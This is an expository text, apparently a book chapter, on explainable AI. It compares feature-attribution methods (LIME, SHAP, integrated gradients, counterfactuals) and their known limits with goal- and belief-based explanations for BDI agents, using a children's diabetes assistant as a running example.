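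Beyond a certain size, a knowledge-based system can become a black box in the sense of the previous section, even though nothing in it is hidden. Thirty independent yes-or-no conditions allow more than a billion combinations, too many for a nurse to check. A trace is still short, readable and faithful for each piece of advice, as it would be for a BDI agent that records goals and plans instead of rules, but it covers only one combination at a time. A nurse who has checked the trace of every warning for a month may still not be able to predict what the assistant will advise when a child has both a fever and a football match.

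## Feature influence in data-driven models

The network in the first version of the diabetes assistant uses a large number of parameters to estimate risk from its inputs, and has no rules that an engineer could trace. The training algorithm started with arbitrary parameter values and adjusted them in small steps until the estimates came close to what had happened to the children in the records. Nobody had to give a reason for any of these values, so an engineer can't look one up.

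A printout of every calculation would be as faithful as a MYCIN trace, but a step that multiplies 0.37 by −1.2 means nothing to a nurse. Most researchers have therefore set the intermediate steps aside and studied how the output depends on the inputs. The usual result is a feature influence, a number saying how much one input contributed to one output. ("Feature" is the field's word for an input variable.)

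### Fitting a simple model around one prediction

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, or LIME. "Model-agnostic" means that the method only runs the model and needs no access to its parameters. The idea resembles drawing a tangent to a curve, since a network that behaves in a complicated way overall may behave simply near one case. For the child with a reading of 4.6, it would work like this:

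1. The designers describe the case as a short list of facts that people understand, such as "glucose is low" and "sport is soon".
2. The program makes thousands of variants of the case by switching some of these facts off at random.
3. It runs the network on each variant and records the estimated risk.
4. It weights each variant by how close it is to the child's real case.
5. It fits a simple model to the weighted results, usually a sum with one coefficient for each of a few facts. These coefficients are the explanation.

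In symbols, the explanation of case x is the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

where f is the network and πₓ gives the weights. L measures how badly g reproduces f near the case, and Ω measures how complicated g is.

LIME can expose serious faults that test accuracy does not reveal. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it classified 94% of the held-out test messages correctly. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. That word appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. In another demonstration, explanations helped graduate students notice that a classifier was telling wolves from huskies by the snow in the photos.

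To test LIME's faithfulness, Ribeiro and colleagues used models that relied on at most ten features for any one case, so they knew which features mattered. LIME recovered more than 90% of those features. This is good evidence, but it comes from models that people could understand without LIME, because researchers can only check an explanation this way when they already know which features the model used.

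The method also has limits that its inventors acknowledged. If the designers' list of facts omits what the model responds to, the explanation cannot include it. For instance, a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro" responds to the colour of the whole image, which a list of image patches cannot show. The model may also be too irregular near the case for any weighted sum to fit, although the program can measure and display the fit. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies the random sampling as another source of uncertainty, so two runs on the same child can produce different coefficients.

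### Shapley values

LIME leaves the programmer to decide how close a variant has to be to count. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed a more principled way to divide a prediction among the model's features. Its method, SHAP, uses the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for sharing a payoff among players who earned it together. In SHAP, the players are the features and the payoff is the difference between the model's output and a base value.

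Suppose the diabetes network gives these risks:

| | Normal glucose | Low glucose |
|---|---|---|
| No sport | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Sport soon | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The child has low glucose and will play sport soon, so the estimate is 0.80. If the base value is 0.10, the rise of 0.70 must be divided between the two factors.

If the factors are added one at a time and each is credited with the change it makes, the credit depends on the order. Adding low glucose first raises the risk from 0.10 to 0.40, so glucose is credited with 0.30 and sport with the remaining 0.40. If sport is added first, it is credited with only 0.10 and glucose with 0.60. A factor's Shapley value is its average credit over the possible orders, which is (0.30 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.45 for glucose and (0.40 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.25 for sport. The two values add up to the total increase in risk, 0.70.

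For any number of features, the value for feature i is

φᵢ = Σ ( |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

Here n is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. The function v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present. The first bracket is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i, and the second is the change in output when i joins S. With two features, each share is one half.

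The Shapley values of 0.45 for low glucose and 0.25 for sport don't show whether the two factors interact. In this network, low glucose alone adds 0.30, sport alone adds 0.10, and having both adds a further 0.30, which the formula splits equally between them. A second network could have the same Shapley values for this child without any interaction. If it gave 0.10 with neither factor, 0.55 with low glucose only, 0.35 with sport only and 0.80 with both, low glucose would always add 0.45 and sport would always add 0.25.

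The difference matters on a rest day. If the assistant displays its message when the risk passes 0.50, low glucose without sport triggers it in the second network (0.55) but not in the first (0.40). A parent could not work this out from the two numbers. The designers could report the interaction as a third number, but a model with 30 inputs has 435 pairs of inputs, as well as larger groups.

Lundberg and Lee defended the formula with a uniqueness theorem. It covers every method that explains a prediction as a base value plus one number for each feature. Only Shapley values have all of the following properties:

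- Local accuracy: the base value and the numbers add up to the model's output.
- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the case receives zero.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, its number does not fall.

LIME also gives a base value and one number per feature, but with its usual weights it can violate local accuracy or consistency. Lundberg and Lee showed that the same fitting procedure produces Shapley values if the programmer weights the variants in one particular way.

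### What it means for an input to be absent

The theorem holds only once someone has fixed v. A network cannot run without a value for glucose, so the designers have to decide what "absent" means. In the table, "absent" meant a normal reading. SHAP software more often substitutes values from other people's records and averages the network's outputs.

The two common ways to average can give different answers about whether a feature mattered at all. Suppose the network ignores the day of the week, and the children mostly play football on Tuesdays. The conditional method averages over records that resemble the present case in the features in S. Football is more common in Tuesday records, so conditioning on Tuesday raises the expected risk, and Tuesday gets credit even though the network never uses it. The marginal method averages over all the records, so Tuesday gets no credit. However, this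 method can combine values that never occur together, such as a football session and three o'clock in the morning, and training did not prepare the network for such cases.

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) calls this a tension between being "true to the model" and being "true to the data". Lundberg and Lee's original definition of SHAP was conditional. According to *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026), the most widely used software computes the marginal version, which SHAP's inventors have since favoured for its causal interpretation. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) regards the usual SHAP scores as flawed and proposes another choice of v. The marginal version seems the better of the two common ones when an explanation has to be faithful to the network, because it gives no credit to inputs the network ignores.

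The exact values are also hard to compute. Thirty features have more than a billion subsets, so programs usually estimate the sum from a sample. *Verified SHAP* (2026) describes a way to calculate provable bounds on the exact values for neural networks. These bounds limit the computational error but don't establish that the chosen v was the right one.

### Integrated gradients

The two methods so far run the model many times without looking inside it. For a neural network, an engineer can also compute the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each input changes slightly. Gradients are quick to compute, but they can miss an obvious influence. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At an input of 2, the gradient is zero, although the input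 is the only reason the output is 1.

Their solution, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline input x′, such as a black image, and moves in a straight line to the actual input x. The program computes the gradient at points along the way, averages it, and multiplies by the distance that each feature travelled:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the network's output, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. In practice, 20 to 300 points are usually enough. The attributions add up to the difference between the network's outputs at the input and at the baseline, a property called completeness. In the flat example, the method correctly attributes the whole change of 1 to the input.

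Shapley values have the same property, but the two methods can still divide the total differently. For example, a function might return the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of 0 for both and actual values of 1 and 3. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the first input, because it is the smaller one all along the straight line from the baseline to the actual values. Shapley values give each input half the credit, because the output stays at 0 until both have risen. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer "seems somewhat subjective".

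"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" also requires implementation invariance, which means that two networks that give the same output for every input must receive the same attributions. Training can settle on different parameters that compute the same function, and the paper argues that the explanation should not depend on which ones it settles on. The paper rejects some older methods because they violate this requirement.

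Shapley values also depend only on the relation between inputs and output, so an engineer could compute them for all three diabetes assistants. If the assistants always gave the same advice, they would receive the same values. Suppose each advises eating exactly when glucose is low and sport is soon, and the engineer counts advice as 1 and silence as 0. Each factor then receives one half, whether a fitted parameter, the nurse's rule or a stored goal produced the advice. For the rule-based assistant, these values would be a poor substitute for the rule because they leave out how the two factors interact.

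Feature influence is thus faithful in a restricted sense. It can correctly identify the inputs that made a difference, but it leaves out everything between them and the output. Sundararajan and colleagues say they have not addressed interactions or "the logic employed by the network". Their method still sometimes helps reveal a fault inside the network. In a network for predicting the activity of molecules, several atoms received identical attributions although they had different neighbours, which led the researchers to discover that the architecture was not combining atom and bond information properly.

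### What the numbers answer

This network's estimate for this child is 0.70 higher than its estimate for a child with normal glucose and no sport. Averaging over every order in which the features can be added attributes 0.45 of that difference to the low glucose reading. The figure of 0.45 applies only to this network, this child and this comparison. A positive value for glucose does not mean that more glucose would raise the risk. In a model that is a weighted sum of independent features, a feature's Shapley value is its weight multiplied by its distance from the average. The weight for glucose is negative and the child's reading is below average, so the product is positive.

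A feature can also influence the estimate without any connection to the outcome. If cold weather made the child's sensor read too low, but temperature had no effect on hypos, a good network would use the temperature to correct the reading, and temperature would receive a number of its own. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor, a variable that improves a prediction only by removing noise from another variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar case in which a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure changes with age, so a model may need age as a correction. The paper reports that LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and counterfactual explanations all give importance to suppressors.

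Haufe and colleagues conclude that these methods cannot answer causal questions or reliably serve the purposes people have for them, such as checking a model against a doctor's knowledge or finding a target for treatment. The number for temperature does correctly reflect that the network uses temperature, which an engineer might want to know. But it would be a mistake to tell the family that cold days cause hypos. Haufe and colleagues are right that users will often make this mistake, because users usually care about the child and not about the network.

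The numbers also give no justification. The nurse could explain that muscles draw glucose from the blood during exercise, but the figure of 0.25 for sport contains no such explanation. The program could just as easily have printed 0.25 for "Tuesday". A reader who finds the figure reasonable for sport but suspicious for Tuesday is using her own medical knowledge.

Feature attributions also cannot show what the system is for, because that depends on what people do with the output. The same network, with the same attributions, could help a family prevent episodes of low blood sugar or help an insurer set premiums.

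### Counterfactual explanations

An explanation can instead describe a change that would have led to a different decision: "If your glucose had been 6.5, the system would not have advised you to eat." Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed such statements to help people understand automated decisions, contest them and alter future ones.

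*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of counterfactual. A weak counterfactual is any case that receives a different decision from the real one, and a strong counterfactual is the closest such case. The statement about 6.5 is probably only weak, because a reading of 5.3 might also have been enough. Finding the closest case requires a measure of distance, and there is no obvious way to compare a rise of 0.7 mmol/L with cancelling football.

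Counterfactuals can show a difference between the two networks that the Shapley values did not. With a cut-off of 0.50, the first network would have given no advice if glucose had been normal (risk 0.20) or if there had been no sport (risk 0.40), so both factors were necessary. The second network would still have given the advice without sport, because the risk would have been 0.55. However, counterfactuals provide less information about how much each factor contributed, and if a case is far above the cut-off, there may be no small change that would reverse the advice.

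They are also limited to the model's own behaviour. The statement about 6.5 would still be true if the child just typed 6.5 into the phone, but this would remove the warning and leave the danger. Haufe and colleagues therefore call it irresponsible to use such statements to recommend ways of changing the real outcome without separate knowledge of what causes it.

### Sanity checks

An explanation of a model should change when the model does. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether this holds for saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influence an image classifier. The tests covered several networks, including the large image classifier Inception v3.

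The first test replaced the trained parameters with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the new maps with the original. Maps from plain gradients and from GradCAM, which uses gradients at a late layer of the network, changed. Maps from Guided BackProp, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, stayed the same even when every parameter was random. Maps from Guided GradCAM, which combines GradCAM with Guided BackProp, also stayed the same.

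In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks to more than 95% accuracy on them, which a large network can achieve by memorising the labels. Guided BackProp still highlighted most of the strokes of a handwritten digit. They compared such maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks outlines without a trained model. The results look very similar, and a person would probably find both convincing.

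As more of the network's layers were randomized, the positive and negative signs in the integrated gradients map soon lost any relation to the original, but the outline of a bird stayed visible. This is probably because the method multiplies gradients by the input, which keeps the image visible regardless of what the network has learned. Someone who looked only at the map could mistake it for a good explanation of a network whose layers were random.

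*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that whether a method passes the original tests depends on the task and the data. When an image could contain both a digit and a shape but only one of them determined the label, plain gradients and Guided BackProp both highlighted the correct object and passed. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that methods that leave the gradients unmodified do respond to random parameters, and that the result depends on how the experimenter randomises them. These findings weaken the case for ranking methods by the original tests, but there is still reason to test. Passing doesn't prove that a map is faithful, because a map can change when the model changes and still misrepresent it.

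### Disagreement between methods

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, studied what happens when an engineer applies several methods to the same prediction. They first interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always used more than one method and 21 had run into disagreements between methods. The interviewees worried when two methods identified different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs, but they did not expect the numbers to match.

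The researchers then applied six methods, including LIME, a version of SHAP and integrated gradients, to eight models and four datasets. The results varied greatly with the kind of data:

- On COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants with seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for some of the defendants.
- On news articles, most pairs agreed on the rank of fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words.
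- On photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed closely about which patches mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90. For individual pixels, the correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, was 0.001.

Some of the apparent agreement between explanation methods means little. Krishna and colleagues compared the methods' top five features on COMPAS, which has only seven features, so any two top-five lists must share at least three.

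In a follow-up survey, people who work with these methods saw pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86% of responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. This may be the most worrying result in the study, because an engineer who can choose freely among conflicting explanations can choose the one that makes the model look best.

Defenders can reply that different methods measure different things. For the function that returns the smaller of two inputs, for example, two methods can disagree without either being wrong. *GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement between methods of the same kind to how they treat interactions and absent features, and looks for regions of the data where the choice makes no difference. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that several sets of axioms single out integrated gradients, but that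 each fixes the type of attribution and the path in advance, so the method still depends on assumptions.

I find this reply convincing as mathematics, but it moves the problem to the user, who has to know which question each method answers.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains models so that explanation methods agree about them more often. This may spare engineers some confusion, although two methods that agree can both be misleading.

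### An impossibility theorem

Many people use attributions to predict what a model would do if an input changed a little. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that a large class of methods can fail completely at this task. The class consists of methods with two properties:

- Completeness: the attributions add up to the output minus the average output over a baseline set of cases.
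- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature receives what it would receive from its own function alone.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

A model with a single input shows why the theorem holds. Completeness requires the attribution to equal the output minus the baseline average. If the risk at a glucose reading of 4.6 is 0.80 and the average is 0.10, glucose receives 0.70. At a reading of 4.8, the risk could fall to 0.60 in one network and rise to 0.90 in another. Glucose still receives 0.70 in both, as long as the networks differ elsewhere in a way that keeps their averages equal. The child therefore cannot tell from the attribution whether a slightly higher reading would be safer.

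The general theorem needs two assumptions. The input must be able to vary around the case, and some of the baseline cases must lie outside the neighbourhood in question. The set of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the case with a compensating shape farther away. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this, but linear models do not. Under these assumptions, any test that uses only the attribution to decide between two kinds of local behaviour obeys

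specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the chance of detecting the behaviour when it is there, and specificity is the chance of correctly ruling it out when it is not. Tossing a coin does equally well as using the model.

The guarantee concerns the worst case, so one objection is that training may rarely produce such networks. Bilodeau and colleagues show that even in a very simple family of curves, the sign of the attribution disagrees with the direction of the curve at least a quarter of the time. They also tested ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They varied one feature at a time to see whether raising it increased the output, and whether the output responded to it at all, then checked whether the attributions would have predicted this. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad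 and LIME, which the theorem does not cover, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on images.

This failure was partly predictable, because the experiment treated a high positive attribution as a sign that raising the feature would raise the output, and the glucose example shows that this reading can be wrong even for a sensible linear model. A defender could fairly say that attributions were never guaranteed to support this reading. But Bilodeau and colleagues cite published work that interprets attributions this way, including a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect.

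*Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (2024) offers a more general defence. It treats explanations as statistics that summarise a complicated function, and suggests interpreting them as carefully as applied statisticians interpret theirs. On this view, the theorem is no more damaging than the fact that two very different groups of people can have the same average height. The comparison is fair, but it implies that an attribution should not appear on a child's phone without a description of what it summarises.

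Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question first and then running the model enough times to answer it. The engineer can enter 4.7, 4.8 and 4.9 to see whether a slightly higher reading would lower the risk. Models with many features can require far more runs. In one of their examples, checking whether a model responds to any of ten pixels takes roughly 20,000 runs, assuming its output cannot change too abruptly.

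### Correlated inputs and complex models

When two inputs carry nearly the same information, a model can learn to rely on either of them. One diabetes network might rely on the planned session and another on its being Tuesday, and the two would usually give the same advice. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that with such inputs no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once, and includes a computer-checked formalisation. Better arithmetic cannot remove this limit. In the paper's example of loan decisions, retraining a model 20 times can make income the top feature in about half the runs and the debt-to-income ratio in the other half. The top feature was unstable in 68% of 77 public datasets.

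*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of models of different types that made the same predictions. Across 20 datasets, 76.8% of the pairs differed on at least one of the three most important features, and 8.0% had none of the three in common. An auditor could find a person's sex among the top features of one model but not the other, although both reached the same decision. Each explanation may be faithful to its own model, so the disagreement is a problem mainly for someone who wants to know why people like a particular applicant are refused loans, since that question is about more than one trained model.

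Researchers have also begun to apply attribution to the internal features of language models instead of their inputs. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared the attribution scores of 116 such features with the effects of altering the features directly. SHAP scores correlated modestly with the size of the effect (0.26 for one kind of predictor and 0.28 for another), but not reliably with its direction.

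Günther and colleagues give the most general account of when these explanations are informative. They count an explanation as informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other cases that the prediction alone leaves possible. SHAP is therefore uninformative about decision trees of unlimited size, and gradients and counterfactuals are uninformative about differentiable functions in general. If the model can be arbitrarily complicated, almost any prediction remains possible for the next input. The same methods become informative when the user knows that the model is simple in some way, for example that a tree has few levels or that the output changes slowly. Günther and colleagues therefore attribute the problem to the task rather than the algorithms.

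Their proofs suggest that designers should publish information about the model along with the explanation. If the diabetes team told the nurse only that the risk falls as glucose rises from 4.6, the nurse wouldn't know whether the trend reverses at 4.7. If the team also guaranteed a limit on how sharply the risk curve bends, the nurse could calculate how far the trend must continue. The team can give that guarantee only if the model is simple enough. Critics such as Cynthia Rudin argue that for high-stakes decisions, designers should go further and use a model that people can read.

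## Goals and beliefs in agents programmed with them

Unlike the diabetes network, the BDI version of the assistant has a purpose that the programmer wrote into it as a goal, together with plans for reaching it. An explanation of the advice to eat can therefore cite the goal, or a belief that led the agent to act on it. Whether this explanation is more than a rule trace in friendlier words depends on what the goals and beliefs do when the program runs.

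### The reasoning cycle

A BDI program consists mainly of plans. A plan has a trigger, such as a new goal or a new belief, a condition that the agent's beliefs must satisfy, and a body that lists the steps to carry out. An interpreter runs the program by repeating a cycle. Koeman, Dennis and colleagues, in *The “Why did you do that?” Button*, describe its usual steps, whose order varies between programming languages:

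1. The agent takes in data from its surroundings, adds new beliefs and removes those that no longer hold.
2. It records each change to its beliefs or goals as an event that may need a response.
3. It finds the plans whose trigger matches an event and whose condition holds, and selects one of them.
4. It chooses one of its intentions, which are plans it has started but not finished.
5. It carries out the next step of that intention, which may be an action, a change to a belief or the adoption of a sub-goal.

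Suppose that at 3:20 p.m. the phone's calendar shows football at 4 p.m. The diabetes agent adds the belief that sport starts soon, which triggers the goal of keeping the child's glucose out of the low range during sport. The agent has no recent reading, so it selects a plan that prompts the child for one. The child enters 4.6. The agent stores this as a belief, which satisfies the condition of another plan. That plan becomes an intention, and its only step is to display "Eat something before you play."

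The rule-based assistant would check the same two facts and give the same advice, but its rules have no further role once the message appears. The BDI agent can keep its goal after sending the message. If the child replies that there is nothing to eat, the plan fails, and the interpreter can look for another plan that serves the same goal, such as alerting a parent. In Gwendolen, the language that Koeman and colleagues used, the interpreter also skips a sub-goal if the agent already believes that it holds. A goal that affects behaviour in these ways is one of the causes of that behaviour, so a faithful explanation can cite it.

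### Goal hierarchy trees

A goal hierarchy tree summarises the choices such an agent can make. The form comes from hierarchical task analysis, which psychologists use to break complex human tasks into parts. In the version that Kaptein uses, the agent's main goal is at the top, its sub-goals branch out below, and its actions are the leaves. Beliefs appear along the branches as conditions for adopting a sub-goal or performing an action. A small tree for the diabetes agent might look like this:

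- **Main goal:** help the child live safely with diabetes.
  - **Sub-goal:** keep glucose out of the low range during sport. *Condition: the agent believes that sport starts soon.*
    - **Action:** prompt for a reading. *Condition: it believes that the last reading is out of date.*
    - **Action:** advise eating. *Condition: it believes that glucose is below 5.0.*
  - **Sub-goal:** teach the child to recognise a hypo. *Condition: the agent believes that the child does not know the signs.*
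    - **Action:** ask a quiz question. *Condition: it believes that the child has time to play.*

The agent performs an action for which every condition along the branch holds. If several actions qualify, Kaptein's agent picks one at random, and if none do, it stays idle until its beliefs change.

Kaptein defines two algorithms for explaining an action from the tree. The belief-based algorithm selects the belief directly above the action, the condition that allowed the action. The goal-based algorithm selects the action's parent goal. For the advice to eat, the belief-based explanation is "Your glucose is below 5.0", and the goal-based explanation is "I want to keep your glucose from going low while you play." Each explanation cites a single element because long explanations can overwhelm people.

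In one of Kaptein's examples, a robot tells a boy called Jimmy to take dextrose, a fast-acting sugar, when he has a hypo (low blood sugar). The goal-based explanation is that the robot wants to teach Jimmy to cope with hypos. The belief-based explanation is that Jimmy does not yet know how to correct his blood sugar.

### What a user can learn from each

A goal gives the purpose of an action. Parents who see that the assistant is trying to prevent a hypo during sport can decide whether they share that aim and roughly predict what else it will do. But the goal does not explain why the agent chose this action over others that serve the same purpose. The prompt for a reading and the advice to eat come under the same goal in the tree, so the goal-based algorithm explains them in the same words.

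The belief distinguishes between them, and it also gives the child something to check. Suppose the reading of 4.6 was taken before lunch. A child who sees "Your glucose is below 5.0" can object that the reading is two hours old and take a new one. The goal-based explanation would be true whether the reading was fresh or stale, so it gives the child no reason to doubt the advice.

However, the belief-based algorithm can miss a false belief because it cites only the belief nearest the action. If the coach has cancelled football, the false belief is that sport starts soon, which is a condition of the sub-goal, not of the action. The child would see an accurate statement about glucose. The goal-based explanation would be more helpful here because it happens to mention playing.

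A user who suspects a mistake may therefore need more than one answer. *Explaining BDI agent behaviour through dialogue* (Dennis and Oren, 2022) treats explanation as an exchange between two parties who may disagree about the agent's beliefs, its plans or the events it responded to. Each party gradually reveals its version of what happened. The child could start with the glucose reading, accept it, and then discover that the agent still has football in its calendar.

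### Where the guarantee of faithfulness comes from

The explanation program can read the same beliefs, goals and plans that the interpreter used to select the action. Its answers can therefore be faithful by construction, for much the same reason as a MYCIN rule trace. The interpreter can record which plan it selected and which condition it checked, whereas a feature attribution has to estimate how much each input affected a network's output.

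The record is important because a tree shows only what an agent could do. Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues, in *AgentSpeaX*, argue that explanations should come from the actual execution, not from the plans as the programmer wrote them. Earlier work explained actions using a tree that did not represent time, which causes problems when an agent repeats an action or a plan calls itself. If the diabetes agent advises a child to eat on Monday before football and again on Thursday before swimming, the tree contains one action for both, but the child may be asking about either occasion. AgentSpeaX uses a time-stamped log to find the beliefs and plans that applied at the moment in question.

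This guarantee depends on what the log contains. AgentSpeaX ignores internal actions whose conditions and effects nobody has described, so its explanations can omit something that mattered. The same paper warns that an agent's behaviour may become harder to trace when a language model writes its plans, because those plans lack a stable symbolic structure.

### How a faithful record can still mislead

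The interpreter matches a goal's name as a string of symbols and does not use its meaning. If the programmer replaced the name "keep glucose out of the low range" with "win the child's affection" everywhere in the code, the assistant would behave exactly as before, but its goal-based explanation would change completely. An explanation that is faithful to the program therefore shows only that this goal, whatever its name, led to the action. Someone has to check separately that the name fits what the plans do.

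The gap can be even wider when the explanation uses a description instead of the name. In PAL, the diabetes project in which Kaptein worked, developers attached a short text to each goal. The software took the text for whichever goal the system was pursuing and placed stock phrases around it. One result began "I hope that you learn when you should ask for help", where "I hope" came from a stock phrase. Koeman and colleagues use a dictionary to translate the program's logical terms into English, and a mistake in the dictionary would display a false sentence without affecting the agent.

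The interpreter also affects how closely a goal's name describes the agent's behaviour. Gwendolen checks whether a sub-goal already holds, which gives the name some connection with the agent's beliefs. Jason, the language of the beer robot, can mark a goal as achieved even after a refusal.

An explanation can also cite one true goal and omit another. The quiz question in the diabetes tree teaches the child about hypos, but the company may have included it partly to keep children opening the app. Each action in a tree has a single parent, so a designer who wanted to represent both goals would have to write the action twice or choose between them. If the designer keeps only the teaching goal, the explanation "I want to teach you to recognise a hypo" is true but incomplete. Omitting a goal is harmless if the user would not care about it, but less so if the parents might object to it.

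Other reasons are missing from the agent program. When several plans are applicable, Gwendolen by default takes the one that appears first in the program. If a child asks why the assistant suggested a snack instead of juice, the true answer may be that the programmer typed the snack plan first. Similarly, the order of MYCIN's questions could depend on when somebody had entered a rule. The beer robot's refusal message attributes the daily limit to the Department of Health, but no belief or goal in its program represents that department.

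### Preferences as reasons

Designers of these agents chose to have them cite goals and beliefs because people do so when they explain each other's behaviour. According to the psychologist Bertram Malle's theory of such explanations, people treat an intentional action as the result of an intention that the person formed for reasons. In *Why Bad Coffee?*, Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues take three kinds of reason from Malle: desires, beliefs and valuings. A valuing directly expresses a positive or negative attitude towards an action or its outcome, such as liking snow.

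Malle also observed that desires are usually easy to infer from the action and its setting, because people in the same situation tend to want similar things. Beliefs are harder to infer, and citing one suggests that the person acting has thought about the circumstances, so people sometimes cite beliefs to make the person they are describing look rational. A designer could do the same for a robot by choosing belief-based explanations. Even if each explanation were faithful, together they could make the robot seem more rational than it is.

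An agent needs valuings when it has more than one way to reach its goal. In the example that gives *Why Bad Coffee?* its title, Jo, an academic, is visiting another university and can get coffee from three places. The kitchen has bad coffee, which is free but requires a staff card. A colleague, Ann, has good coffee in her office, but Jo can get it only when Ann is there. The shop has very good coffee that costs money. Jo cares most about quality, then about price, then about distance.

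The model stores these options in a tree and labels each with its quality, cost and distance. Suppose a staff card is available, Ann is out, and Jo goes to the shop. To explain the choice, the algorithm collects three things:

1. the condition that made the chosen option possible (Jo had money);
2. the conditions that ruled out other options (Ann was not in her office);
3. a preference for the chosen option over any that remained (Jo prefers the shop's coffee to the kitchen's).

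The explanation can also include the goal, an earlier plan that failed, and a later step that the action prepared for, as when an agent goes to the kitchen to use the machine there.

If the diabetes agent had a second plan for low glucose, which was to advise postponing football, it would need a valuing to explain its choice. The belief that glucose is below 5.0 and the goal of avoiding a hypo support both plans, so they don't explain why the agent advised eating rather than postponing. If the designers stored a preference for options that let the child play, and the interpreter used it to select the plan, the explanation can cite that preference. If the agent chose at random, or took the first plan in the file, an explanation that cited a preference would be plausible but false.

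### "Why not?"

A child may well ask about something the agent did not do, as in "Why didn't you warn me yesterday?" The log could show that the agent never adopted the goal because it had no belief that sport was planned, that the plan's condition failed because the reading was 5.2, or that the agent selected another plan. Koeman and colleagues adapted earlier methods for the users of robots. Those methods were designed for programmers and answered both "why" and "why not" questions from a record of the program's execution.

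The agent may also have had no plan for the situation. For example, it might have plans for football and swimming but not for a school dance. The program can then report that it found no matching plan, but not why the programmer never wrote one.

Many questions compare two actions, as in "Why did you tell me to eat rather than postpone football?" To answer them, AgentSpeaX first gathers every factor that contributed to the action. It writes each factor in one of three forms:

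- D:(G, t) means that the agent was pursuing goal G at time t.
- B:(C, t) means that it believed condition C at time t.
- V:(P₁ < P₂, t) means that it preferred plan P₂ to plan P₁ at time t.

It then removes any factor that would have supported the alternative equally well and keeps the beliefs and preferences that bear on the difference. For the question about football, this removes the goal of avoiding a hypo and the belief about low glucose, leaving the preference for letting the child play. Davies and Esfandiari, in *Ex-Plan*, answer the same kind of question by combining the agent's log with the triggers and conditions of its plans.

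This makes the answer much shorter, and everything left in it is still a cause. But if the user has misunderstood the situation, the factors it removes may include the false belief. For example, a child who asks why she should eat rather than postpone football will not learn from the answer that the agent's glucose reading is out of date.

### One log, three accounts

The log of a BDI agent is far too detailed for most users. The multi-level framework of Yan and colleagues translates it step by step into more abstract accounts, which they call narratives. Their tool searches the log of a Jason agent for patterns of events. For example, when the interpreter selects a plan and then creates an intention, the tool combines these into one design-level event, a new intention. At that level, an action is explained by the intention that contained it, and the intention by the goal it served.

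Yan and colleagues tested the idea by putting a fault into the beer robot. When the fridge is empty, the robot orders five bottles from a supermarket. After the delivery, it should add the belief that beer is available and then try again to serve its owner. They removed the line that adds the belief, so the robot ordered five more bottles. The ordinary output on the programmer's screen showed repeated deliveries but no error. The framework would describe the second order like this:

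- **Implementation level:** After the goal "has(owner, beer)" was created, the interpreter selected plan p__2. The condition of this plan is "not available(beer, fridge)", and its first step sends an order for five beers to the supermarket.
- **Design level:** The robot adopted the goal that its owner should have a beer and formed an intention to pursue it with the ordering plan. It sent the order as part of that intention.
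- **Domain level:** The robot ordered new stock because the owner had asked for a beer and there was no beer available.

The implementation-level account lets a programmer find the fault. The plan's condition shows that the robot had no belief that the fridge contained beer, although a delivery had just arrived. The design-level account is true but less useful here, because the tool explains actions by intentions and goals, not by the beliefs in the plan's condition.

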